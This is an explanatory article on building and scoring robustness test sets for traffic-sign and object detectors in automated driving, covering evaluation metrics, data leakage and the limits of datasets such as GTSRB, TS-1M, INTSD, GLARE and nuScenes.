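# Building robust test sets for traffic-sign and object detection from driving datasets

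## What a robustness test set is and how detections are scored

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "stop sign" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use detectors to find road signs, vehicles and people in their camera images. A robustness test set is a collection of labelled images for measuring how well a detector works in conditions that differ from those in its training images, such as at night when most of the training images show daylight. Most such sets come from recorded drives. Engineers select images from the footage, mark the class and position of the objects in them, and compare the detector's boxes with these marks, called the ground truth.

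An ordinary test set is often a poor test of robustness because its average score can hide important failures. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that many easy cases can mask a few difficult ones in a mean score, for example when a test set has too many large, unobstructed objects. They also describe a failure of this kind, in which someone places an adversarial patch (a pattern designed to mislead a network) near a junction, the detector misses the stop sign, and the car does not stop.

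### Naming a cropped sign and finding one in a frame

Traffic-sign classification is easy to confuse with detection. A sign classifier takes a crop, an image of a sign that someone has already found and cut out, and returns one label. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-1M, a collection of more than a million sign images from many sources, in which a model assigns each crop to one of 454 categories. Its low-clarity test consists of crops under 30×30 pixels. This is a fair test of naming small signs, but it doesn't measure how often a model misses a sign or reports one on an empty stretch of road.

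A detector also has to find the sign in the image. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs may cover as little as 10×10 pixels at a distance of 200 metres. The Chinese street images in *Detecting Small Signs from Large Images* (2017) measure 2048×2048 pixels, so a 10×10 sign would take up about one pixel in 42,000.

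Altered signs that fool a classifier can have little effect on a detector. A group led by Ivan Evtimov put posters and stickers on stop signs and showed that two sign classifiers then gave the wrong label. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to cropping. The classifiers had received tight cut-outs resized to 32×32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector places its own boxes, never quite accurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and at varying scale.

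*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that the original alterations were too weak to fool detectors, but it also presented stronger posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign, so detectors aren't necessarily safer than classifiers. Detectors also fail in ways that a test on crops cannot measure. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the detector found only 30% of the unaltered stop signs in full scenes, because many of them were far away. That figure doesn't indicate how current detectors perform, but a test on crops still can't measure how well a detector finds signs, because a person has already located them.

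### Frames, drives, tracks and sign instances

Suppose a car records a twenty-minute trip with a camera that takes ten images a second. Each image is a frame, and the whole recording of 12,000 frames is a drive (or sequence). On the way, the car approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second. The sign is visible from 60 metres away until the car passes it, so it appears in 60 frames. These frames form one track, and the physical sign is one sign instance. If the car takes the same road the next morning, there is a second drive and a second track, but still one sign instance.

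The score and the amount of evidence both depend on whether one counts images or signs. If a sign appears in 60 frames and a detector finds it in only the last 45, the detector has missed a quarter of the images but none of the signs. The 60 frames also provide much less evidence than 60 separate trials, because neighbouring frames are near-duplicates, images that differ only in minor detail.

### Training, validation and test sets

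Developers divide their labelled images into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to choose between settings and to notice when the network has begun to memorise the training images, and the test set only for the final score. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019), for example, divides its street images from around the world into 36,589 for training, 5,320 for validation and 10,544 for testing, and keeps the test annotations private so that nobody can tune a model to them.

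The standard assumption is that the training and test images are independent samples from the same distribution. "Same distribution" means that both come from the same mix of roads, weather, cameras and objects. "Independent" means, roughly, that choosing one image does not affect which others are chosen. The test score estimates performance on new images of the same kind only if both conditions hold.

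A robustness test set deliberately drops half of this assumption, that test images follow the same distribution as training images. Night images, for example, are collected because they differ from the daylight images used in training, and Abrecht and colleagues accept that test sets for a specific weakness need not follow the general distribution. The test images should still be independent of the training images. If some of the sixty frames of the stop sign go into training and the rest into the test set, the detector is tested on a sign it has already learned. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) discusses the independence requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The paper lists common violations, including splitting consecutive video frames between training and test sets and using data from identical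 streets and weather. This problem is generally called leakage. Information about the test images reaches the model during training, so the score overstates performance on new data.

### From boxes to a score

Scoring starts with deciding when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

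The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If the predicted box for a 10×10-pixel sign is the right size but sits two pixels too far right and two too low, the predicted and true boxes share 64 pixels and together cover 136. The IoU is 0.47, so the detection fails at the common threshold of 0.5. The same two-pixel error on a 100×100-pixel sign gives an IoU of 0.92.

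Ertler and colleagues set out the matching rules in a typical form. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. When several detections fit the same sign, only the one with the highest confidence counts, and the others are false positives, as are boxes on advertisements or empty wall. A sign without any matching detection is a false negative. (In their scoring the match ignores the class label at first. The label comes in afterwards, when they compute a score for each class.) From the counts follow two fractions:

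- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of detections that are correct.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Some researchers prefer to report misses. Lazar and colleagues use the object miss ratio, which is 1 minus recall, and report a value of 0.49% over 221,068 sequences of Qualcomm's own data. This value is not comparable with the single-frame score of a camera detector, because it is for a complete system that combines the camera with a laser scanner and tracks signs over time.

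Precision and recall depend on the confidence threshold a detection must meet to count. A lower threshold lets in more real signs and usually more mistakes. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole range of thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The curve comes from ranking all detections of a class from most to least confident and, at each entry, computing precision and recall for the list up to that point.

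For example, a test set might contain four real signs, and a detector might return five detections. In order of confidence, the detections are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Rank | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.2500 |
| 2 | right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.2500 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 |
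| 4 | right | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| 5 | wrong | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |

The areas add up to an AP of 0.6875. The detector never finds the fourth sign, so the last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing, and even a perfect ranking of these five detections would give an AP of only 0.75.

Benchmarks differ in how they compute the area. As *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes, PASCAL VOC, an older object-detection competition, originally read the curve at 11 evenly spaced recall values, while COCO, whose rules most later work follows, uses 101. At each value, both take the highest precision at that recall or higher. For the example above, the two methods give 0.682 and 0.691. COCO also averages the score over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. This typically lowers the score considerably, because a loose box that passes at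 0.50 fails at 0.75. Scores for normal and hard conditions are therefore comparable only if they are computed the same way.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, though some papers also use the term for the average over IoU thresholds. Ertler and colleagues report several versions of these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their best detector reached an AP of 88.4 for finding signs of any kind, with 74.0 on small signs (an area under 32×32 pixels) and 93.7 on large ones (over 96×96). When the system also had to name each sign, its mAP over 313 classes was 83.4. The five-point difference only roughly measures how much naming lowers the score, because mAP gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

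AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size, which matters particularly for robustness. Suppose the five detections in the table have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 by day, and the car acts on any detection that scores at least 0.5. At night every score halves, but their order stays the same. AP is still 0.6875, but no detection reaches the threshold, so the car responds to none of the signs. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on bad weather usually reports AP or mAP rather than performance at a specified deployment threshold. It would be better to report recall at a fixed threshold alongside AP.

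### The robustness drop and three kinds of hard condition

The robustness drop is the score under normal conditions minus the score under the harder condition. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) express it as a percentage of the normal score and set it to zero when the detector does better under the harder condition. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, and tested them on ACDC, a collection of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The mAP of one detector, YOLO11m, fell from 0.682 in clear weather to 0.317 at night, a drop of 0.365, or 54%.

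Measuring the drop in score as a percentage instead of an absolute difference can change the ranking, so either figure is hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it. DETR, another of the five detectors, fell from 0.280 to 0.104 at night. That 63% drop makes it less robust than YOLO11m in percentage terms, but its absolute drop was less than half as large, mainly because its daytime score was lower.

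The fog result is odder. YOLO11m scored 0.688 in fog, slightly better than in clear weather, which Mahin and colleagues count as a drop of zero. Its score for people fell by 10%, but higher scores for buses and trucks made up for this in the mean, and the fog images contain just 23 buses. The foggy scenes were probably easier for reasons unrelated to fog, since they come from a different dataset, with other roads and cameras. The claim that the design isolates the effect of the environment therefore seems too strong, because the measured drop also reflects every other difference between BDD100K and ACDC.

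Hard conditions come in three main kinds. The first is natural change, such as night, rain or a different country. Real footage of it is the most convincing evidence, but it is scarce (Foggy Driving, a well-known set, has 101 images) and rarely allows one condition to be varied at a time. The second is controlled corruption, in which software adds blur, noise or synthetic fog to a clear image at a stated severity. This allows the same scene to be tested with and without the damage, though the damage may not look much like real weather. The third is deliberate alteration of the object itself, as with the stickers on the stop signs. Success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another. For example, Abrecht and colleagues point out that training a network to resist deliberate attacks can reduce its robustness to some corruptions.

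### The steps of construction

ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues present it, covers a dataset from written requirements through design, collection and labelling to checking and maintenance. Building a robustness test set from recorded drives involves five steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

1. Choose the footage. If all the drives come from one city and one camera, the score may not hold anywhere else.
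2. Choose the hard conditions. If the hard images also differ from the normal ones in roads, cameras or mix of objects, the drop measures all of these at once.
3. Split the images into training, validation and test sets. If frames from one drive end up on both sides, leakage makes the detector look better than it is.
4. Annotate the objects. If the annotators overlook a sign, a detector that finds it receives a false positive, and if another detector drew the first boxes, the ground truth may share that detector's blind spots.
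5. Score the detections. If only a single mean comes out at the end, a detector can fail on people in fog and still show a drop of zero.

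## What traffic-sign datasets can and cannot test

The first step in building a robustness test set is choosing footage, usually starting with existing datasets. Most of the well-known sign datasets began as training material or competition data and consist mainly of daytime images. The well-known datasets include the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), its detection counterpart (GTSDB), LISA (named after a laboratory in San Diego), Tsinghua-Tencent 100K (TT100K), and the Russian Traffic Sign Dataset (RTSD). The Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset (INTSD) and GLARE are smaller collections that cover darkness and sun glare, respectively.

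| Dataset | Country | Classes | Size | Images | Conditions | Tracks identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,840 images | crops | day | yes, in the training set |
| GTSDB | Germany | 43, in 4 groups | 900 images, 1,206 labels | frames | well lit | no |
| LISA with extension | United States | 47 and 35 | 12,248 images, 13,949 labels | frames | mostly dry, sunny or cloudy | yes |
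| TT100K | China | 221 | 100,000 images, 26,349 labels | frames | mainly day | none reported |
| RTSD | Russia | 156 | 179,138 images, 104,358 labels | frames | mainly day | physical signs counted |
| Mapillary | worldwide | 313 or 400 | 105,830 images, 354,154 labels | frames | mainly day | none reported |
| TS-1M | worldwide | 454 | about 975,000 original images | crops | mixed | none reported |
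| INTSD | India | 41 | 11,016 images, 14,044 labels | frames | night, some rain | none reported |
| GLARE | United States | 41 | 2,157 images and labels | frames | sun glare | by video clip |

Mishra and Lone (2025) compiled many of these figures in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, and Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi (2015) give those for GTSDB and LISA in *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs*. Published counts often disagree, probably because some include every label and others leave out labels with few examples. Zhao and colleagues, for example, list 127 classes for TT100K and 106 for RTSD. Only 45 of TT100K's classes have more than 100 examples. Mishra and Lone also mark GTSRB as a dataset in which no physical sign appears twice, although it contains 30 images of each sign. They say the same of TT100K and the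 Mapillary set, so the claim needs checking before anyone relies on it.

The full-frame datasets suit different tests and have different limits. GTSDB has only about 28 labels per class, so scores are steadier for its four broad groups, such as danger signs and prohibitions, than for its 43 classes. Møgelmose and colleagues report that the best detectors were close to perfect on it by 2015. About 90,000 of TT100K's images contain no signs, so they are useful for counting false positives. RTSD's labels cover 15,630 physical signs, with about seven images of each. The Mapillary set marks signs that are partly hidden, ambiguous or cut off by the edge of the frame, so testers can score them separately.

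LISA is a poor choice for testing detectors in bad weather. Møgelmose and colleagues attribute this to "the magnificent sunny Californian weather" and advise researchers who need adverse conditions to use other datasets. They recorded the entire LISA extension from one car with a fixed camera, and its signs cluster along the right-hand side of the road. A detector could do well on it partly by learning where signs usually appear in the frame, which would help less if the camera were mounted elsewhere.

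### What GTSRB's selection rules remove

GTSRB shows how reasonable rules for tidying a dataset can remove hard cases. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe how they built it. They recorded about ten hours of video on German roads in March, October and November 2010, always by day, at 25 frames a second. They then labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. (Their conference paper of 2011 gives about 133,000 images.) Three rules reduced this material to 51,840 images in 43 classes:

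1. Discard every track with fewer than 30 images.
2. Discard every class with fewer than 9 tracks.
3. If a remaining track has more than 30 images, keep 30 at equal intervals.

Since every track ends up with exactly 30 images, the final dataset contains 1,728 signs. The first two rules therefore removed 688 signs, more than a quarter of the original total.

The first rule removes signs that the camera saw for less than 1.2 seconds, the time it takes to record 30 images at 25 frames a second. If a sign is large enough to label from 40 metres away, a car travelling at 100 km/h records 36 images of it before passing, so the sign stays in the dataset. At 130 km/h the car records only 27, and the sign is removed. The rule also removes signs that a lorry hides until the last moment. A car has the least time to read these signs, so a high GTSRB score is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise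 signs it sees only briefly.

The second rule removed 27 of the 70 classes. It applies after the first rule, so the dataset can lose a class partly because of where its signs stand. For example, if a class has twelve signs and the car passes four of them too quickly, only eight tracks remain, and the second rule removes the whole class. Rare signs are a particular concern for robustness because a network has few examples of them to learn from.

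The third rule, which limits the number of images per track and takes them at equal intervals, is sound. Tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, and the long ones came from slow driving. Without a limit, near-duplicates of stop, yield and low speed-limit signs would have dominated the data. Equal intervals also preserve variety, since distant views have low resolution and close ones often have motion blur. Anyone building a robustness set from recorded drives could keep this rule and put the short tracks and rare classes into separate test sets instead of deleting them.

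### Human and machine scores on GTSRB

The 2011 competition had two stages. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, reports results from the first, which are easy to mistake for the final ones. The best program reached 98.98% accuracy, compared with 99.81% for 36 human volunteers who each classified 350 images. The organisers had set no limit on entries, and a few teams submitted so many variants that they were in effect tuning their programs to the test set. The organisers then introduced a limit of ten.

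The second stage used 12,630 new images, and the order reversed. A committee of convolutional neural networks scored 99.46%, the best person scored 99.22%, and 32 people averaged 98.84%. This is weak evidence that machines had overtaken people. The average human score was almost one percentage point lower than in the first stage, although the procedure was much the same, and that drop is about four times the gap between the committee and the best person.

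The gap is about 30 images, the length of a single track. Stallkamp and colleagues found it statistically significant (p = 0.014), but their test treats each image as a separate trial, and the 12,630 images show only 421 signs. One overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. Replacing a few signs in the test set could easily have changed the order again.

*GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) cites an accuracy of about 99.7% for later networks, or about 38 errors in 12,630 images. GTSRB is saturated, which means that the best scores are so close to the maximum that small differences between them carry little information. Some of the remaining errors also come from the dataset rather than the network, such as two of the committee's mistakes, which were caused by inaccurate annotations that left the sign off centre.

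A saturated benchmark can still reveal weaknesses when results are broken down by sign type or image size. In the 2011 results, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) scored 96.14% overall but only 87.50% on derestriction signs, which mark the end of a restriction. People did better as the signs got larger, but the programs became less accurate again on the largest images, which show signs close to the car. Stallkamp and colleagues suggest motion blur and ghost images, in which the sign appears twice, as possible reasons.

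GTSRB can also expose mistakes in a new system. A simple linear classifier reached 95.68% in 2011, so a modern network that trains on the same data and scores lower probably has a fault in its code or settings. GTSRB also remains useful for testing networks trained on signs from other countries, as Zhao and colleagues do.

### TS-1M: held-out regions, rare classes and small crops

TS-1M combines GTSRB, TT100K, RTSD, LISA, the Mapillary set and many smaller collections. It exceeds a million images only because it includes altered copies. Zhao and colleagues started with about 975,000 crops and added about 293,000 copies that they had rotated, shifted, recoloured or blurred. Each copy is in the same split as its original, so the test set also contains copies. If the copies are spread evenly, they make up nearly a quarter of the test images, and overall accuracy partly measures how well a model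 handles artificial changes.

Merging so many sources also makes mistakes about origin likely. For example, the overview of sources lists the dataset "British Columbia traffic signs" as British, although British Columbia is in Canada. This probably doesn't affect the results below, but a test that removes a region from training depends on correct region labels.

To measure transfer to new regions, Zhao and colleagues trained each model ten times, once per target dataset. Each time they left the target and all other images from its region out of the training data, then tested the model on the target. Mapillary covers the whole world, so for that target they left out only Mapillary itself. The table gives the accuracy of four of their 19 models in per cent. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are an older and a newer convolutional network, MAE was trained on images with missing patches, and CLIP was trained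 on pairs of images and captions.

| Model | Full test set | Ten held-out targets | Classes with under 40 test images | Crops under 30×30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6 | 89.0 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3 | 91.4 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| MAE | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| CLIP | 95.3 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The averages for the held-out targets hide large differences. On the Polish set, ResNet50 scored 84.6% and CLIP 97.2%. CLIP came first on every target except GTSRB, where the 19 models ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%. All 19 did worse there than the 2011 linear classifier, which was trained on German signs. The comparison slightly disadvantages the modern models, which were trained on 454 classes rather than 43, but it still suggests that training on the target country's signs can matter more than using a better network.

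CLIP's lead may partly reflect its earlier training, because the exclusions apply only to each model's training on TS-1M. CLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of images and captions from the internet, which may well have included Polish or German signs. Zhao and colleagues warn that differences in earlier training affect the comparison. The 3.6-point difference between ResNet50's first two scores also does not isolate the effect of moving to a new region, because the two tests use different images. Testing two versions of ResNet50 on the same test images from the target region, one trained with images from that region and one without, would measure the effect more cleanly.

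The rare-class test in TS-1M is milder than it sounds. The test set holds about 18% of each class's images, so a class with 40 test images has roughly 177 for training. If those training images came from tracks like GTSRB's, they would show about six physical signs. ResNet50 still loses 8.8 points on the rare classes, and CLIP loses 2.4. Signs with only one or two known examples would probably be harder.

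Small crops lower ResNet50's accuracy by 4.9 points and CLIP's by 2.2. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and gives every class equal weight, falls further, from 85.7 to 75.5 for ResNet50 and from 91.1 to 85.8 for CLIP. Overall accuracy stays high because many common signs remain recognisable at this size.

Zhao and colleagues call this a low-clarity test, but crop size is the only criterion. The set includes a sharp, well-lit crop of 28×28 pixels but excludes a 100×100 crop that is smeared by motion, bleached by headlights or half covered by a branch. Overexposure, which a size limit doesn't detect, caused the committee's many errors on the right-of-way sign in GTSRB. Blur can also be worst in large crops, since nearby signs move fastest across the image. A good result therefore doesn't show that a model can cope with blur, glare, darkness or obstruction.

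### Night and sun glare

Mishra and Lone collected INTSD in six Indian districts with a cheap action camera and several smartphones. Of its 10,004 night images, 4,000 contain no sign. Their main experiment used eight classes that INTSD shares with an Indian daytime dataset. After training on the daytime images, YOLO-TS, a detector designed for traffic signs, reached an mAP of 5.3% at night (at an IoU threshold of 0.5). Adding a matching number of night images to the training set raised this to 91.8%. When Mishra and Lone supplied correct crops of the signs, the version trained on daytime images still classified 72% of the night signs correctly, so a test on crops would have missed most of the failure.

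Darkness alone probably doesn't explain a score of 5.3%. In the earlier comparison of clear and dark scenes, YOLO11m lost only about half its mAP at night. The Indian day and night images come from different collections, which may also differ in camera or typical sign size. INTSD includes 1,012 daytime images from the same routes. Mishra and Lone suggest using these to convert images between day and night, but the daytime images would also make a good control. If the detector trained on daytime images did well on them, darkness would be the likely cause of its failure at night.

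A good result on one night dataset may not carry over to another. LENS-Net, Mishra and Lone's own system, leads on INTSD with an mAP of 94.5%, compared with 90.8% for YOLO-TS. On CNTSSS, a Chinese night set with three broad classes, YOLO-TS scores 76.5% and LENS-Net 69.2%.

INTSD also leaves out the hardest frames of night driving, because Mishra and Lone took one frame a second from their videos and discarded those in which severe glare or motion blur had made every sign unrecognisable. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) returned to the uncut recordings and labelled every frame of three source videos and a fourth containing unfamiliar signs, 50,732 frames in total. YOLO-TS fell from 90.8% on the selected images to 70.5% on the videos, and LENS-Net fell from 94.5% to 65.7%, which reversed their ranking.

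Mishra and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of selected images overstate performance on the road by 20 to 30 points. The evidence for a drop is convincing, particularly since the detectors had presumably trained on frames from the same recordings, which should have made the test videos easier. The size of the drop is less certain, because about 85% of the labels come from one video of dense city traffic and the fourth video includes kinds of sign that INTSD doesn't cover. Unreadable signs can't explain much of the drop, because the video annotations leave them out too. Most of it probably comes from frames where a sign is visible but hard to make out.

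GLARE covers the opposite problem, too much light. Gray and colleagues collected 463 dashcam videos around Orlando, found sun glare in 163 of them, and used 18 minutes of footage from 33. Detectors trained on LISA, which has no strong glare, averaged an mAP of 19.4 on these images (over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95). The average was 39.6 after training on glare images and 42.3 after training on a mixture.

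These figures show that training on similar footage helps, but they don't isolate the effect of glare, because LISA comes from California and GLARE from Florida, with different cameras. Gray and colleagues set aside 300 videos that lacked glare, signs or both. Any of these that showed signs without glare would have made a natural comparison, because they came from the same cameras and area.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street datasets, finds that each GLARE image has only one labelled sign, even where several are visible, and that the choice of sign changes between neighbouring frames. If an image shows two signs and a perfect detector finds both, one of the detections counts as a false positive. This could partly explain why scores are low even after training on glare. The survey also finds that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs,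 whereas Gray and colleagues describe it as on or near them. Before using GLARE, testers should label the missing signs and record how close the glare is to each sign.

### Matching class lists across countries

Before testing a detector on another country's signs, one has to decide which classes correspond. As of 2015, 62 countries had ratified the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, under which most signs have a distinctive shape and a strongly coloured border or background. The stop sign looks the same in the United States, but Møgelmose and colleagues point out that most other American signs are white rectangles, many with only text. European and American speed limit signs serve the same purpose, but a detector has to learn them separately because the European sign is a number in a red circle and the American one is a black number on a white rectangle.

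One solution is to keep only the classes that the datasets share. This makes the scores easier to compare but discards much of the data. Mishra and Lone's comparison of day and night uses 8 of INTSD's 41 classes. CRTS, an earlier collection that Zhao and colleagues describe, combines ten datasets but keeps only 46 common classes. Testing only shared classes also leaves out the signs peculiar to each country, which are likely to be the hardest for a detector trained elsewhere.

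TS-1M instead merges classes with equivalent meanings. Zhao and colleagues compared the graphics and traffic meaning of each class, and kept signs apart if they differed in number, direction, type of vehicle or function. Speed limits of 30 and 40 therefore stay separate, as do "no parking" and "no stopping". Units can still cause problems even with careful rules. For example, a class called "speed limit 50" should not include both German and American signs, because 50 miles per hour is about 80 km/h.

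The choice of classes may also explain why ResNet50 scored 90.7% on ARTS, an American dataset, after Zhao and colleagues had removed American images from its training data. American signs look so different that this score is hard to explain unless the training data still included similar designs from other countries or most of the test images show widely shared designs. Per-class accuracy would help settle the question.

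Combining two class lists without merging the classes that overlap creates a different problem. Mishra and Lone also trained models on a combination of INTSD and CNTSSS with 44 classes, which is the sum of INTSD's 41 and CNTSSS's 3. If they joined the lists this way, a warning sign could need a specific label in an Indian image and a broad one in a Chinese image. A model could then learn to recognise the country or camera and choose its labels accordingly, which would raise its score without making it better at reading signs.

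Datasets also differ in which objects are labeled as signs. Advertisements are the largest class in INTSD, with 4,204 of its 14,044 labels. A correct box on an advertisement is therefore a true positive in INTSD but a false positive in the Mapillary scoring described earlier.

The treatment of signs without a counterpart can change the result completely. Suppose a European detector runs on American images that contain 100 signs, of which 40 belong to classes it knows. It finds and correctly names 36 of these. It also draws boxes around 30 of the other 60 signs and gives them European labels. There are three ways to score this:

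| Treatment of the 60 unmatched signs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them from the ground truth | 36/66 = 0.55 | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| Keep them as signs the detector should name | 36/66 = 0.55 | 36/100 = 0.36 |
| Ignore all detections on them | 36/36 = 1.00 | 36/40 = 0.90 |

Ignoring these detections is the fairest way to measure how well the detector recognises familiar signs in a new country. But a car that mistakes an unknown sign for a familiar one may act on the error, so the tester should report the 30 wrong labels separately.

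## What general driving datasets can and cannot test

Sign datasets label little besides signs, so testing detection of vehicles and people requires general driving datasets. These contain boxes for cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, but most lack detailed sign labels. Many have no sign boxes, and others put every sign into one class, so they can't test whether a detector can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

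The table covers nine established datasets and two newer ones, KITScenes Multimodal and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. ZOD stands for Zenseact Open Dataset.

| Dataset | Places | Conditions | Cameras | Object classes | Sign boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | around Karlsruhe | dry autumn daylight | front, 10 images/s | 3 scored | none |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | fair-weather daylight, spring to autumn | front, 17 images/s | 8 | none, only sign pixels |
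| BDD100K | mainly New York and San Francisco Bay Area | day, night, rain, snow | front, 30 images/s | 10 | yes, without type |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | day, night, rain | 6 cameras, 12 images/s | 10 scored | none |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | day, night, varied weather | 5 cameras, 10 images/s | 3 in images | 3D only, without type |
| Argoverse 2 | six US cities | mixed weather and hours | 7 cameras and a stereo pair, 20 images/s | 26 scored | 3D only, few types |
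| ZOD | 14 European countries | day, night, varied weather | one front camera | road users, animals, roadside objects | yes, with type |
| ONCE | Chinese cities | day, night, rain | 7 cameras | 5 | none |
| SODA10M | 32 Chinese cities | day, night, rain | front, one image per 10 s | 6 | none |
| KITScenes | Karlsruhe, Frankfurt, Sindelfingen | summer 2025 to spring 2026, some night | 9 cameras, 10 images/s | no moving objects yet | 3D, 120 types |
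| NVIDIA | 25 countries | day, night, varied weather | 7 cameras | none public | none public |

*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes and compares its sensors with those of several older datasets. *CROWD* (2026) presents a worldwide dashcam collection and lists the places and hours that many of those older datasets cover.

Only ZOD and KITScenes are suitable for testing recognition of many sign types. ZOD has labels for only one frame per recording, which limits near-duplicates but prevents a tester from following one sign as the car approaches. In KITScenes, annotators placed each sign as a 3D shape on a detailed map, and software can project that shape into every image where the sign should appear. Nobody has to draw the resulting boxes by hand, and all boxes for the same physical sign share an identity.

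The projection alone doesn't show whether a lorry is blocking the view of a sign. Schwarzkopf and colleagues therefore use lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to remove hidden signs from their test. Lidar works less well in bad weather, so this check may be least reliable in the conditions a robustness test is meant to cover. Testers should check a sample of the foggy and rainy images by hand.

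Most of the older datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes, BDD100K, nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2, keep their official test labels private. A developer submits detections to a server and receives scores, but can't score the rainy night images separately. Robustness studies therefore often use the public validation sets. Cityscapes has 500 validation images, BDD100K has 10,000, and nuScenes has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each (*ReDrive*, 2026). Developers also use these sets to choose settings, so the scores tend to be somewhat optimistic. A safer method is to set aside some training drives before training begins and use their labels for the final test.

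Datasets with 3D labels need another check before they can test an ordinary image detector, because the smallest upright rectangle around a projected 3D box is often larger than the visible object, particularly when a car stands at an angle. A detector that draws a tight box around the visible car gets a lower IoU even though its box is more accurate. For nuScenes, the simplest solution is to use its companion dataset nuImages, whose 2D boxes were labelled directly in the images.

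### Few places and few cameras

A dataset can contain many images from a small area. Schwarzkopf and colleagues put the mapped area at 5 km² for nuScenes, 17 km² for the Argoverse 2 sensor recordings and 76 km² for Waymo. A nuScenes score measures how well a detector works in parts of Boston and Singapore, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a Polish village, however many frames the test contains. Cityscapes covers far more towns, but its images show fair weather and daylight, so they cannot test a detector in snow or darkness.

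NVIDIA's collection has the widest coverage. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) lists 1,727 hours of footage from more than 2,500 cities, divided into 310,895 clips of 20 seconds. CROWD gives the same number of hours but only 306,152 clips, which would last about 1,701 hours at 20 seconds each. The two clip counts probably come from different releases, so testers should record which release they used. Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that the collection has no public annotations, so for now testers need to label the footage before using it as a test set. They must also accept NVIDIA's licence to download it.

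Most research datasets use one camera arrangement, and the number of pixels an object covers depends on the camera. The KITScenes car carries different cameras: a surround camera has 3,200 pixels across a view of 87.1 degrees, and the long-range camera has 5,320 pixels across 88.4 degrees. With an ideal lens, a sign 60 centimetres wide and 100 metres away is about 10 pixels wide in the surround image and 16 in the long-range image. At the usual limit of 32 pixels, the same sign counts as small beyond 32 metres for the surround camera and beyond 51 metres for the long-range camera.

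A detector may do worse on a new dataset simply because the signs are smaller in the images. Reporting recall by both distance and pixel size helps separate the effect of sign size from the detector's own performance. Recall at a given distance measures what the whole system can do on the road, while recall at a given pixel size measures how well the detector uses the image it receives.

### Scenes that somebody chose

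Datasets are rarely a random sample of driving. The nuScenes team looked for interesting scenes, such as dense traffic and unusual objects, because hours of empty road would add little. Schwarzkopf and colleagues selected every KITScenes scene by hand for varied traffic and road layouts, as well as good annotation and localisation quality. Choosing interesting scenes probably makes a test harder than normal driving, while choosing scenes for quality may make it easier, for example if scenes are left out because heavy rain disturbed the sensors.

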